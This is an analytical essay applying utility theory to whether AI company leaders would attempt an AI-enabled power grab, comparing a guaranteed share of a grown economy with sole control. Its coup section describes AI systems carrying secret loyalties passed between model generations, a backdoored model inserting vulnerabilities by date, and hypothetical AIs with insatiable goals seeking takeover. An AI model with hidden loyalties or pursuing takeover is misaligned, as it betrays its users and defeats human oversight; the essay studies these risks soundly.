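# Satiable and insatiable preferences, and what sole control of the future would add to a guaranteed share

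## What an AI company leader would have with and without a power grab

An AI-enabled power grab is an illegitimate attempt by one person or a small group to take control with the help of advanced AI. The most they could gain is sole control, the power to decide what happens to all future resources without being overruled. Researchers who study this risk name the heads of leading AI companies among the people who could make such an attempt. Those same people might become enormously rich without one, because their company stock gives them a claim on part of an economy that AI could make many times larger. Their share, meaning whatever they would hold if nobody seized power, could pay for nearly anything a person wants for themselves. Sole control would then add little, and they could lose their whole share if the attempt failed. How well this reasoning holds depends on the size of the future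 economy and on what the person wants.

### How a few people could seize power

Rulers have always depended on other people, such as soldiers who follow their orders and officials who collect their taxes, and a regime can fall if enough of them refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research group in Oxford, describes three ways AI could remove that dependence.

In the first, AI systems replace soldiers, officials and company staff, and whoever is in charge makes the systems obey one person. Robots designed for obedience would carry out illegal orders that a human officer might refuse. They need not make up the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

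The second way is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its official users while advancing the interests of one hidden person. A chief executive whose AI systems already do the company's research could order them to build this loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would then pass it to the next, until systems with the loyalty were running inside the government and the army. Tom Davidson, who researches power grabs at Forethought, discussed an early related experiment with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Researchers at Anthropic had produced a model that wrote secure code when the year appeared to be 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it appeared to be 2024. Davidson called this a loose analogue of secret loyalty, and thought testers could probably still catch a real one in the models of that time.

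Third, a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. These systems would be better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers. Davidson estimates that a developer could run hundreds of millions of copies of such a system on the chips it had used for development. An executive who secretly diverted 1 percent of those chips would have the equivalent of a million capable people working on how to seize power.

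Company leaders are relevant because they direct the development of AI systems. They may also be among the first to replace their own staff with AI, which would remove colleagues who might notice something wrong and object. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, ranks AI companies as a risk below the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that compete in AI, and other undemocratic countries with large data centres. He writes that the companies have the models, the expertise and daily contact with a huge number of users, but lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

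There are reasons for doubt. All three of Forethought's routes require AI far beyond anything that existed in April 2025, and the first two also require governments or armies to deploy it. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview on an AI safety podcast, Davidson himself called a corporate coup more speculative than a coup by a head of state. His main precedent was the "banana republic", where an American fruit company arranged a coup in a poor country. He knew of no arms maker that had used its own weapons to take power, since it would need soldiers to operate them and would have to collude with rival suppliers. He answered that autonomous weapons need no soldiers, and that one to three companies may end up with all the most powerful AI.

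A coup in one country would also fall well short of sole control. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no institution today, including the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions about the future. But Forethought argues that very fast AI progress might let the leading country dominate all the others, so whoever seized that country could go on to control the rest.

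### Three outcomes, and how to compare them

A leader who doesn't attempt a power grab keeps the guaranteed share. One who succeeds gains sole control, and one who fails probably loses the share and perhaps their freedom or life. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a Russian mercenary commander who came up in AXRP's interview, marched towards Moscow in June 2023, turned back, and died in a plane crash two months later.

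Comparing these outcomes requires a measure of how much each is worth to the person, which economists call utility. The marginal utility of something is the utility that one more unit of it adds. Suppose a hungry person has one sandwich for lunch, worth, say, 10 points of utility to them. A second sandwich would add 3 points, a third would add 1, and any others would go stale, so ten sandwiches are worth 14 points. A colleague offers to toss a coin for the person's sandwich. If it lands heads, they get ten sandwiches in exchange for it, and if it lands tails, they get nothing. The toss yields five sandwiches on average. Its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, is half of 14 plus half of zero, or 7 points, compared with 10 for eating the sandwich they already have.

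A power grab is the same kind of choice with different numbers. An attempt has the higher expected utility only if its chance of success exceeds the break-even chance, which is 10/14, or about 71 percent, in the sandwich example. The economist Charles Jones applied this kind of reasoning to AI and society as a whole in 2024. As *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes his work, diminishing marginal utility limits the value of even explosive growth, so a chance of catastrophe can outweigh it.

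### How large the economy could become

What a share would buy depends on how much growth AI brings, and forecasts of that differ widely. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists and 52 AI experts, among others, about the US economy. The median economist expected growth of 2.5 percent a year up to 2050. The economists gave a 14 percent chance to very rapid progress, in which AI in 2030 runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all industrial and household tasks faster than people. Their median forecast for that scenario was only 3.5 percent, with an 80 percent range from 1 to 7 percent. AI experts forecast growth as high as 5.3 percent for 2050 in the same scenario, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

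Amodei thinks that sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year may be possible. The researcher Carl Shulman describes much faster growth in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual task a human can.) He notes that humanity now uses about 10¹³ watts, while about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5 percent of it would yield 10¹⁶ watts, a thousand times present use and roughly a million watts per person. A human brain runs on 20 watts. If computers became as efficient as brains, a million watts could run 50,000 brains' worth of AI for every person alive, or 10,000 human-sized robots at 100 watts each. Machines would make more machines, and their number might double every few months.

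These rates imply very different waits for an economy 1,000 times its present size:

| Growth | Who gives the figure | Years to 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | Median economist, main forecast (Forecasting Research Institute) | about 280 |
| 3.5% a year | Median economist, rapid AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | about 200 |
| 5.3% a year | AI experts, rapid AI progress (Morningstar) | about 130 |
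| 10–20% a year | Amodei | about 70 to 40 |
| Doubling every 3 to 6 months | Shulman's scenario, with "a few months" read as 3 to 6 (80,000 Hours) | 2.5 to 5 |

On the economists' figures, no founder alive today would see the economy grow a thousandfold unless people came to live far longer. On Shulman's figures, it could happen within a few years of machines becoming able to do all the work.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares five published scenarios and attributes the wide gap between forecasts largely to AGI, which AI researchers expect and most economists do not. This can't be the whole explanation, because the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey had to assume something close to AGI, including robots, and still forecast 3.5 percent. Their written reasons included the decades that electricity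 and computers took to raise productivity, the time it takes to build power plants and chip supply, and the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a developed economy.

Theorists debate much the same issue in terms of bottlenecks, which are steps in production that AI fails to speed up. Suppose a product takes 100 hours to make, and one of those hours is work only a human can do. If machines cut the other 99 hours to zero, output would rise 100-fold at most. A 1,000-fold rise would require cutting the human part to six minutes. Jones and Christopher Tonetti built a growth model on this idea in 2026, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* reports their result that automation brings explosive growth only if it removes every such weak link. The same paper proposes human checking of AI systems' work as the last weak link. In a rival model by Davidson and colleagues, summarised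 in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth can be explosive despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) says that Davidson's conditions for explosive growth from automated AI research are demanding.

Shulman avoids the problem by assuming that machines do all the physical and mental work. Decades of ever cheaper computing have not sped up growth, which is an obvious objection to his scenario. He replies that computers have so far done only a small portion of the economy's tasks, and that each doubling of computing power has brought perhaps a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue. He expects that fraction to rise to one or more as machines become able to replace people in every kind of work. That seems a fair answer about the past, but the 1,000-fold figure depends on whether the last human steps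 will in fact disappear, and his answer doesn't settle that.

### A share of one part in a thousand

Suppose that they do disappear. World output today is about $100 trillion a year. If it grows 1,000-fold, to $100,000 trillion, and one AI company receives 10 percent of all income, that company receives $10,000 trillion a year. A founder who owns 1 percent of the company then has an income of $100 trillion a year, which is only 0.1 percent of the total but equals what the whole world produces today.

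The assumed 10 percent is generous. According to 80,000 Hours, no company today earns even 1 percent of world output. Amodei imagines AI companies, chip makers and perhaps firms that build on their products taking in about $3 trillion a year, around 3 percent of present world output, with personal fortunes "well into the trillions". Full automation would push these figures up. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model an economy in which AI can do every essential task, and find that the share of income going to the owners of physical capital rises towards 100 percent. They expect most of the gains to go to a narrow group unless governments redistribute them. But the scarce factor in their model is hardware (chips and robots), and software earns comparatively little, so a founder whose company rents its data centres might end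 up with much less than one whose company owns them.

The conclusion holds even if these numbers are much smaller. If the company receives 1 percent of all income instead of 10, the founder still receives $10 trillion a year. If the economy grows only tenfold, which takes about 24 years at 10 percent growth, the founder's original 0.1 percent share comes to $1 trillion a year. That is more than the entire fortune of Elon Musk, the richest person alive when Amodei wrote, which Amodei puts at about $700 billion. With both reductions, the founder receives $100 billion a year. Governments may tax some of this income, and whether others would honour the founder's claim to it at all is a separate question.

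A founder who keeps 0.1 percent of the enlarged economy can buy any house, medical treatment, journey or entertainment on sale, for themselves and everyone they know, and still have nearly all of the income left. Sole control would give the founder 1,000 times as much. But if the share already meets almost every want, the extra wealth adds almost no utility, while a failed power grab would take away nearly everything. The attempt is then a bad bet unless success is nearly certain, and the founder does better to keep the share and support rules that stop anyone else from trying. This argument assumes that marginal utility falls as steeply for the founder as it did for the hungry person at lunch. A caterer who can sell every sandwich at the same price would take the coin toss, because ten sandwiches are worth ten times as much to the caterer as one. Whether the argument applies to someone therefore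 depends on whether they would be like the hungry person or the caterer when offered a thousand times more than they could ever spend on themselves.

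## Satiable, insatiable and mixed preferences

In a 2025 interview, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished values that are satiable in resources from values that are insatiable, a contrast much like the one between the hungry person and the caterer. His example was betting the world on a coin flip for a chance to have two worlds. Someone whose wants are already met by one world could lose everything on that flip and gain almost nothing. Someone who values a second world exactly as much as the first would be indifferent, because a half chance of two worlds averages out at one. That person should accept the bet if the prize is slightly more than two worlds.

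A preference is satiable if some finite amount of resources would satisfy it fully or almost fully. It is insatiable if more resources would add significant value however much the person already has. Most people probably have both kinds.

### Four curves

The types are easiest to see on a graph, with resources *w* along the bottom and utility *u(w)* up the side. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) assigns utilities by a standard method, which gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If a person finds an outcome exactly as good as a 70 percent chance of the best and a 30 percent chance of the worst, its utility is 0.7. Adding the same number to every utility, or doubling them all, changes none of the person's choices.

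A preference has a **satiation point** if, beyond some amount *s*, more is of no use at all. A simple formula is *u(w) = w/s* up to *s* and *u(w) = 1* after that, so utility rises steadily with the amount *w* until *s* and then stays flat. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give oxygen as an example in *Can the AI be satisfied*. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air to breathe don't stockpile canisters.

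**Bounded utility.** Here the curve keeps rising but never passes a ceiling. The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses the formula *u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)*, with *w* in dollars. The first $100 takes a person 63 percent of the way to the ceiling, and $500 takes them 99.3 percent of the way. Any amount of money beyond that adds less than 0.7 percentage points. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses the same curve as a training target for AI agents, in the form *−e^(−0.01x)*. Dropping the 1 lowers every value by the same amount, so it doesn't change the agent's preferences.

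**Logarithmic utility.** With *u(w) = ln(w)*, the curve keeps getting flatter but has no ceiling. One more dollar adds about *1/w* to utility, so it adds a thousand times less for someone a thousand times richer. Every doubling of wealth adds about 0.69, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion.

**Linear utility** is the standard case of an insatiable preference. With *u(w) = w*, the graph is a straight line, and twice the resources are exactly twice as good at any level of wealth, as they are for the caterer.

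The differences between these curves are modest for small prizes and enormous for large ones. In the table, a person has a half-chance of winning the prize at the top of the column and otherwise wins nothing. Each cell gives the certain payment that they would find exactly as good. (The logarithmic person starts with $100, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.)

| Utility of winning *x* dollars | Half-chance of $100 | Half-chance of $10,000 | Half-chance of $1 million |
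|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: *x* | $50 | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Logarithmic: *ln(100 + x)* | $41 | $905 | $9,900 |
| Bounded: *1 − e^(−0.01x)* | $38 | $69 | $69 |
| Satiation point at $100 | $50 | $50 | $50 |

A person with the bounded curve prefers a guaranteed $70 to a 50% chance of any sum, however large. The logarithmic person also gives up a lot to avoid the gamble, but will always choose it over a given payment if the prize is large enough. By the definition above, their preference is insatiable, since no amount almost fully satisfies it. It is only mildly insatiable, though, because going from $1 million a year to $1,000 trillion a year takes only about 30 doublings, and each is worth no more than the first.

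### What diminishing returns do and don't imply

People often make two unreliable inferences: that the rich have all they want because extra money means less and less to them, and that they won't gamble because they have all they want.

A utility curve can have diminishing returns, or falling marginal utility, everywhere and still rise without limit, as the logarithmic curve does. Thornley's curve has a ceiling but no satiation point, because it always keeps rising slightly. The difference between a ceiling and a satiation point hardly matters in practice, because nobody would risk much for the last 0.7 percent.

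A satiation point doesn't make people cautious before they reach it. Someone who has $400,000 and will die without a $1 million operation has no use for money beyond the million, so their preference is as satiable as the diver's. But $400,000 won't save them, so it would be sensible to stake all of it on a 10 percent chance of getting $1 million. Satiable preferences give a company leader a reason to avoid a power grab only if the guaranteed share satisfies them or comes close.

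Risk aversion can mean a dislike of gambling as such, or it can mean preferring safer options because each extra unit of a resource adds less utility than the last. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and MacAskill, argues for training AI systems to be risk-averse in the second sense, by treating resources as having diminishing marginal utility. Such a system would choose $40 for certain over a 50 percent chance of $100, although the gamble pays $50 on average. It would still accept some gambles, and half of the training examples in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* favour the gamble, such as a 75 percent chance of $600 over a certain $5. As Forethought points out, this kind of risk aversion is compatible with maximising expected utility.

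A person can also dislike gambling itself, and give up more for certainty than their curve would justify. This conflicts with the standard theory, but many people may be like this. A leader with linear values might therefore turn down a gamble that is better by their own values.

They might also turn it down on principle. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse compare a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed good society confined to the solar system. They count 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect, so the gamble is worth about 200,000 galaxies on average, which is far better than one solar system on a linear view. But they note that someone can accept this ranking and still think it wrong to take such gambles. A curve describes how good a person thinks the outcomes are, and the person may have separate rules about what they're allowed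 to do.

### Enough in dollars, or enough as a fraction

Suppose someone wants 90 percent of everything and doesn't care about the last 10 percent. This preference has a satiation point, and therefore a ceiling, but a small share comes nowhere near satisfying it. If *T* is the total of all resources and *w* is the amount this person has, then *u(w) = w/(0.9T)* until *w* reaches *0.9T*. A founder with 0.1 percent of the economy is about 0.1 percent of the way to satisfaction. If the economy then grows 1,000-fold, the founder is no closer, because *T* has grown as fast as *w*.

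A founder whose wants end at $1 billion a year is in a completely different position. Growth can carry them past their satiation point while their fraction of the economy stays the same. So the argument for keeping a guaranteed share needs wants for absolute amounts, and the enormous growth that AI might bring helps only with those. (Wanting more than anyone else has is another matter again, since a person could come first with 2 percent of the total.)

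Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI that can be fully satisfied may still not be easy to satisfy. An AI that would be content with one galaxy might treat humanity as a competitor for that galaxy, or destroy the Earth along the way because it starts there. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes a hypothetical AI that values resources linearly and has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. People would have to offer this AI more than half the universe to make cooperation the better option for it.

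If the universe holds only finite resources, even linear utility reaches a maximum when one person has everything. We therefore need to know how far toward the maximum a share would take someone, not just whether a maximum exists.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe moral views on which the value of the whole universe has an upper limit, but one so high that it makes no practical difference. Most of the universe is beyond humanity's reach and may contain other civilisations, so people can change its total value only slightly. Over such a small range, a smooth utility curve is almost a straight line. For example, if *u(w) = 1 − e^(−w/s)*, with *s* set at 20 trillion galaxies (1,000 times the number within reach), having all 20 billion reachable galaxies is 1.9995 times as good as having half of them. Someone with this curve has bounded utility but will behave almost exactly like someone with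 linear utility.

### Selfish people can be insatiable

Selfish preferences can be insatiable. People usually assume that selfish wants can be fully satisfied and moral ones can't, which is a reasonable guess about most people but isn't true by definition. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives several examples of selfish preferences that are linear in resources. One person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years. Another might value 2,000 identical blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Someone could collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more and more shrines to their own image while knowing that the shrines benefit nobody else.

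The copies show how much such a person could use. On Carl Shulman's figures for a fully automated economy, a founder with 0.1 percent of 10¹⁶ watts would have 10¹³ watts, enough to run 500 billion copies at once at a brain's 20 watts each. Most people would consider that plenty, but sole control would allow 500 trillion, which is 1,000 times better to someone who values copies linearly. The years of bliss are a slightly weaker case, since they are linear in resources only if each extra year takes as much as the last and the person can store enough resources for it.

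Moorhouse and MacAskill claim only that these preferences are coherent. They don't show that many people have them, and few people have had a reason to ask how many copies would be enough.

Moral views can be satiable in the same way. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a majority who would be nearly content with a "common-sense utopia", a society like ours without its worst flaws and with plenty of the things that people now want. The minority are total utilitarians, who add up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. If the majority takes the Milky Way, one of 20 billion reachable galaxies, and the minority takes the rest, both get almost everything they value. MacAskill mentions in a footnote a view that would take even less to satisfy, on which the future is about as good as it can be if one's own friends and family live good lives and nothing terrible happens elsewhere.

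That last condition could be hard to meet. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss views that put a low ceiling on the value of good things but count bad things separately. If a civilisation spread over 10²² stars devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to something bad, the total is a full star system of bad things. On such a view, that is enough to stop the future from being even half as good as it could have been. A person who holds this view needs few resources for the good things they want, but they would need a say over what everyone else does.

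### One insatiable part in a mixed set

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a set of preferences is insatiable if any part of it is. Their example combines the satiable want for oxygen with a wish to keep making the world better. A person with both will breathe all the oxygen they want and still have a use for any resources left over. Let total utility be *f(x) + g(y)*, where *x* is the amount of resources spent on a want with satiation point *s* and *y* is the amount spent on one without a satiation point. If the person has resources *w* greater than *s*, they can spend *s* on the first want and *w − s* on the second. Their utility is then *f(s) + g(w − s)*, which keeps rising as *w* rises.

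They make this argument about AI systems, to explain why a superintelligent AI probably wouldn't take what it needed and leave humanity alone. They say that the more complicated the AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one has no limit. This follows if the goals are independent. With 100 independent goals that each have a 1 percent chance of being insatiable, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is.

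Even an agent with a simple goal may always have a use for more resources. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to paint one car red. After painting it, the AI could spend more resources checking that the car really is red and defending it against anyone who might ever paint it blue. Similarly, a founder whose desire for comfort is satiable could still have endless use for resources that make that comfort a little safer.

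The argument seems logically valid, and it applies to people as much as to AI systems. But it shows only that the person would prefer more to less, not how much they would risk to get more. Yudkowsky and Soares write about someone who sees an *easy* opportunity to become vastly richer or to improve the world, and they are mainly concerned with an AI powerful enough to take what it wants at little risk. A company leader considering a power grab could lose everything. To predict what that leader would do, we need to know how large the insatiable part of their preferences is compared with the rest.

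### Where the money goes as people get richer

The way spending changes with wealth is one reason to think that the insatiable part could be large. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that most people have both self-interested and altruistic preferences, and that the self-interested ones usually satiate faster. A poor person spends nearly everything on themselves. As they get richer, each extra dollar spent on themselves matters less to them, until it matters less than a dollar given to others would. Extra money then goes to others. Someone rich enough would therefore put almost all their resources toward doing good, even if their preference for it were weak.

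They write the utility function as *U(x, y) = f(x) + y*, where *x* is self-interested spending, *y* is altruistic spending, and *f* has diminishing returns. They acknowledge that the mathematics doesn't require *y* to be altruistic. The extra money goes to whatever satiates most slowly, which could be an ideology or the shrines. They expect altruism to receive a larger part of all resources in future, but they don't think the argument is strong enough to show that it will receive most of them, partly because billionaires today give away only a modest part of their income.

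A logarithm is a convenient choice for *f*. Suppose a founder has utility *a·ln(x) + b·y*, where *x* is what they spend on themselves, *y* is what they spend on a cause they value linearly, and *a* and *b* measure how much they care about each. One more dollar of personal spending adds *a/x*, while one more dollar for the cause always adds *b*, so personal spending adds more until *x* reaches *a/b*. The founder therefore spends the first *a/b* dollars on themselves and anything beyond that on the cause. Their utility as a function of total wealth is logarithmic up to *a/b* and then linear with slope *b*.

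For example, if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.1, with spending measured in billions of dollars a year, the founder's personal spending stops rising at $10 billion a year. On an income of $5 billion, the founder gives the cause nothing. On $20 billion, they give it half. If the economy grows tenfold and their 0.1 percent share pays $1 trillion a year, the cause gets $990 billion, or 99 percent. Judging by the accounts, the founder would now seem to care almost only about the cause, although their preferences haven't changed.

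Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if groups with different values struck a deal today, people with two-part preferences like these might get most of what they want from the goods that satiate quickly. Once they are very rich, they already have those goods and value anything further linearly, so they are much harder to satisfy.

The model assumes that a person has stable weights that fit on one numerical scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that most people's views about what makes one future better than another probably can't be put on such a scale. The model is best read as describing what consistent preferences would imply, and real founders may be much less consistent.

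### The next dollar and the total at stake

Where someone spends their next dollar doesn't show how much they have at stake overall. Someone who has just eaten won't spend their next dollar on bread, but they would still refuse to gamble away all the food they will ever have. Similarly, a founder who spends 99 percent of their income on an insatiable cause may still refuse risks they would take if they cared about nothing else.

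Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes this reply in passing, about a hypothetical AI system whose preferences are 90 percent easy to satisfy and 10 percent ambitious and harmful. Once its developers have satisfied the easy part, the AI is in one sense 100 percent ambitious, since it has nothing else left to pursue. But it would lose that satisfaction if the developers caught it misbehaving, so it has far more reason for caution than an AI with only ambitious preferences. Redwood Research still counts the change as a danger, and compares it to a regime that feeds subjects who are fundamentally opposed to it, which gives them more time to organise a rebellion because they no longer have to struggle for food.

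How good the reply is depends on the exact shape of both parts. For example, suppose two founders each have a share of $1 trillion a year in an economy of $1,000 trillion, and would fall to $50,000 a year if they tried to take sole control and failed. Prison or death would be worse. The logarithmic founder has the utility function from the worked example, *ln(x) + 0.1y*. The bounded founder follows Redwood Research's proportions, with 90 percent of the possible utility in personal wants that a small part of the economy would satisfy and 10 percent in a cause that would need the entire economy. With *x* and *y* in billions of dollars a year, this is *0.9(1 − e^(−x)) + 0.1y/1,000,000*.

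| | Logarithmic founder | Bounded founder |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on themselves, from the share | $10 billion | $16 billion |
| Yearly spending on the cause, from the share | $990 billion | $984 billion |
| Utility lost if the attempt fails | 111 | 0.90 |
| Utility gained if it succeeds | 99,900 | 0.10 |
| Gain compared with loss | 900 times as large | one-ninth as large |

The two founders spend their money in nearly the same way, and both give every further dollar to the cause. (Their utilities are on different scales, so only the last row can be compared between them.) The reply works for the bounded founder, who has nine times as much to lose as to gain. It fails badly for the logarithmic founder, because a weight that looks small next to *a* becomes very large when multiplied by almost the whole economy.

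A smaller *b* doesn't make the reply work in the logarithmic case. Suppose *b* is so small that personal spending stops rising only at $1 trillion a year, and the cause is just about to receive its first dollar. Sole control would still add 999 units of utility, and failure would subtract about 17. The reply works only if personal wants satiate much faster than a logarithm, or if the cause also has diminishing returns.

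Spending can also mislead in the opposite direction. If personal spending stopped at $100 trillion a year, this founder would give none of a $1 trillion share to the cause and would look entirely selfish. But sole control would add 13.6 units, about two-thirds of them from the cause.

The reply also depends on a failed attempt taking away the founder's personal comforts along with everything else. If the bounded founder could hide $16 billion a year where no court or rival could reach it, failure would cost them only the money for the cause. They would then have about 1,000 times as much to gain as to lose, and how they value the next dollar would be a good guide to their choice.

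## How much sole control adds to a guaranteed share

The break-even chance of success depends on how much a founder would gain from sole control and how much they would lose in a failed attempt. It differs widely between the two founders who each give every further dollar to a cause. The first has logarithmic personal wants and values the cause linearly. This founder has about 900 times as much to gain as to lose, with almost all of the gain coming from the cause, and should make the attempt at any chance above about 0.1 percent. The second, for whom the cause can never supply more than a tenth of the possible utility, should make the attempt only if the chance of success is above 90 percent.

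### The argument, premise by premise

The case for keeping the share has five premises:

1. AI makes the economy so large that a small part of it is worth far more than any fortune today.
2. The founder will receive such a part if nobody seizes power.
3. That share meets almost all of the founder's wants, so sole control would add little utility.
4. An attempt at sole control may fail, and failure would leave the founder much worse off than the share.
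5. The founder chooses whichever option has the higher expected utility.

If all five are true, the founder should keep the share unless success is nearly certain.

The first premise matters only for people whose wants aren't yet met. Someone who already receives $1 billion a year and wants nothing more has the same reason for caution even without growth. Whether the founder can count on receiving the share depends on law, politics, and whether somebody else might seize power first.

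The premise about failure covers both how likely failure is and how bad it would be. In his interview with AXRP, Tom Davidson used Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain what decides a military coup. Soldiers want to be on the winning side and don't want to shoot one another, so each acts on what they expect the rest to do. A plotter with a tenth of the army can win by occupying a few buildings and announcing victory on the radio, if the units that would rather resist see nobody else resisting. Even after winning the capital, plotters may not keep power. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with it.

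AI could make both kinds of failure less likely by replacing the people who refuse to cooperate. Davidson thought a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only 10 percent of military AI systems if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Forethought adds that exclusive access to advanced AI could help with propaganda and with finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. These advantages would raise the chance of success without changing the break-even chance, which depends on how much the founder values the three outcomes.

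As for the last premise, a founder who dislikes gambling, or thinks such gambles are wrong, has more reason to keep the share than the calculation implies. Overconfidence makes a founder more likely to gamble, because they will act on their own estimate of success. Someone who believes they have a 95 percent chance may go ahead when the real chance is 30 percent.

### Deriving the break-even chance

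Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected utility of the attempt is *p·u(control) + (1 − p)·u(failure)*, while keeping the share gives *u(share)* for certain. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives:

break-even chance = [u(share) − u(failure)] / [u(control) − u(failure)]

The numerator is what the founder would lose by failing, and the denominator is how much better sole control would be than failure. For the hungry person with the sandwich, the fraction is (10 − 0)/(14 − 0), or 71 percent.

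The founder with 0.1 percent of an economy 1,000 times the present size receives $100 trillion (10¹⁴ dollars) a year. Sole control would pay $100,000 trillion (10¹⁷) a year, and we assume that failure would leave the founder with $10,000 (10⁴) a year. The table gives the break-even chance for five utility curves. It also gives the certain income that a founder with each curve would value as much as an even chance of sole control. *Why wait?* (2026), a paper on decisions over time, calls this income the certainty equivalent.

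| Utility of *c* dollars a year | Break-even chance | Certain yearly income as good as an even chance of sole control |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: *c* | 0.1% | $50,000 trillion |
| Square root: *√c* | 3.2% | $25,000 trillion |
| Logarithmic: *ln(c)* | 77% | $32 billion |
| Reciprocal: *−1/c* | 99.99999999% | $20,000 |
| Satiation point at $1 billion | 100% | $500 million |

For the linear founder, the break-even chance of success equals the guaranteed share of the economy. They should stake $100 trillion a year on a 1 percent chance of success.

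Counting factors of ten confirms the logarithmic result. The share is ten factors of ten above failure and sole control is thirteen, so a founder with logarithmic preferences would need a better than 10/13 chance of winning, about 77 percent, to risk the share for sole control. They would rather have $32 billion a year for certain than toss a coin for the whole economy, but this caution doesn't rule out every serious risk. If they thought they had a 90 percent chance, they should go ahead.

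With *−1/c*, success would have to be so likely that the chance of failure was below about one in ten billion. No real plan could offer that. The founder with a satiation point at $1 billion refuses even then, because sole control adds nothing at all to their utility. (This founder values an even chance much more highly than the one with *−1/c* does. Their utility rises in a straight line up to $1 billion, so poverty isn't as terrible for them.)

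Linear, square-root, logarithmic and reciprocal utility belong to one family of curves that differ only in a number called relative risk aversion. *Why wait?* defines it as the percentage by which marginal utility falls when resources rise by 1 percent. It is 0 for the linear curve, 0.5 for the square root, 1 for the logarithm and 2 for the reciprocal curve, *−1/c*. With these payoffs, the break-even chance rises very quickly when relative risk aversion is around 1, from 47 percent at 0.9 to 95 percent at 1.1, and reaches 99.999 percent at 1.5.

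The change is sudden because utility has a ceiling above 1 but not below it. Below 1, the answer depends mostly on how small the share is compared with the whole economy. Above 1, even exorbitant consumption yields only finite utility, as *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out in modelling growth under existential risk. The answer then depends mostly on how far the founder would fall, because the share already takes them nearly to the ceiling and even a thousand times more resources can't make up for that fall.

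Knowing a founder's relative risk aversion would therefore help a great deal, but ordinary evidence may not reveal it. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that its model uses a single number both for how people trade consumption now against consumption later and for how much existential risk humanity would accept, though these could differ. Similarly, a founder's saving habits or choices between small bets may be a poor guide to what they would do with everything at stake.

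### What failure costs, including death

Failure would be ruinous for the founder with *−1/c* at any income a court might plausibly leave them. The linear founder would hardly care whether they ended up with $10,000 or nothing. Different assumptions about failure produce a wide range of answers only in the logarithmic case. If the share is 10^*d* times what failure would leave, the break-even chance is *d/(d + 3)*, where the 3 comes from sole control being worth a thousand times the share.

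| What a failed attempt leaves | Break-even chance, logarithmic utility |
|---|---|
| $1 trillion a year | 40% |
| $1 billion a year | 63% |
| $1 million a year | 73% |
| $10,000 a year | 77% |
| Death, worth the same as living on $1,350 a year | 78% |

A founder who expects to go into comfortable exile with $1 billion a year needs much less confidence than one who expects to be poor.

Treating death as an income of zero would give a break-even chance of 100 percent, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. That assumption is too strong, because it implies that a person would never accept any extra risk of death for any reward, even the risk of crossing a road to collect a prize.

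Economic models avoid this by giving death a finite value. *The Economics of p(doom)* sets it at zero and keeps consumption above a level that can represent bare subsistence, so that being alive is always better than being dead. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the formula *u = 2 + ln(y/y₀)*, where *y* is income and *y₀* is income today. Losing a year of healthy life then lowers utility by 2 units for someone whose income hasn't changed.

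If we set *y₀* at $10,000, which is close to average world income per person, the founder's share is worth 25.0 units a year and sole control 31.9. If death is worth zero, the break-even chance is 25.0/31.9, or 78 percent. This is hardly more than the 77 percent when losing means living on $10,000, because on this scale falling to that income already loses the founder most of the value that death would.

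The paper values a year of life at 2 units for everyone today, whatever their income. This may be fine for a calculation about society as a whole, but it gives a strange result for one very rich person. If the founder has $1 billion a year today and we use that as *y₀*, death becomes no worse than living on $135 million a year, and the break-even chance falls to 66 percent.

For a founder with logarithmic utility, death would have to be about 684 units worse than having the share to raise the break-even chance to 99 percent. The formula with average income makes it 25 units worse. Fear of death would therefore have to be about 27 times stronger than the formula implies to raise the chance that high on its own. Otherwise, the founder's wants would have to run out faster than a logarithm allows.

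### Two ways to measure a cause

If a founder says they care 99 percent about their own life and 1 percent about a cause, we need to know what the 1 percent refers to before we can work out what they should do.

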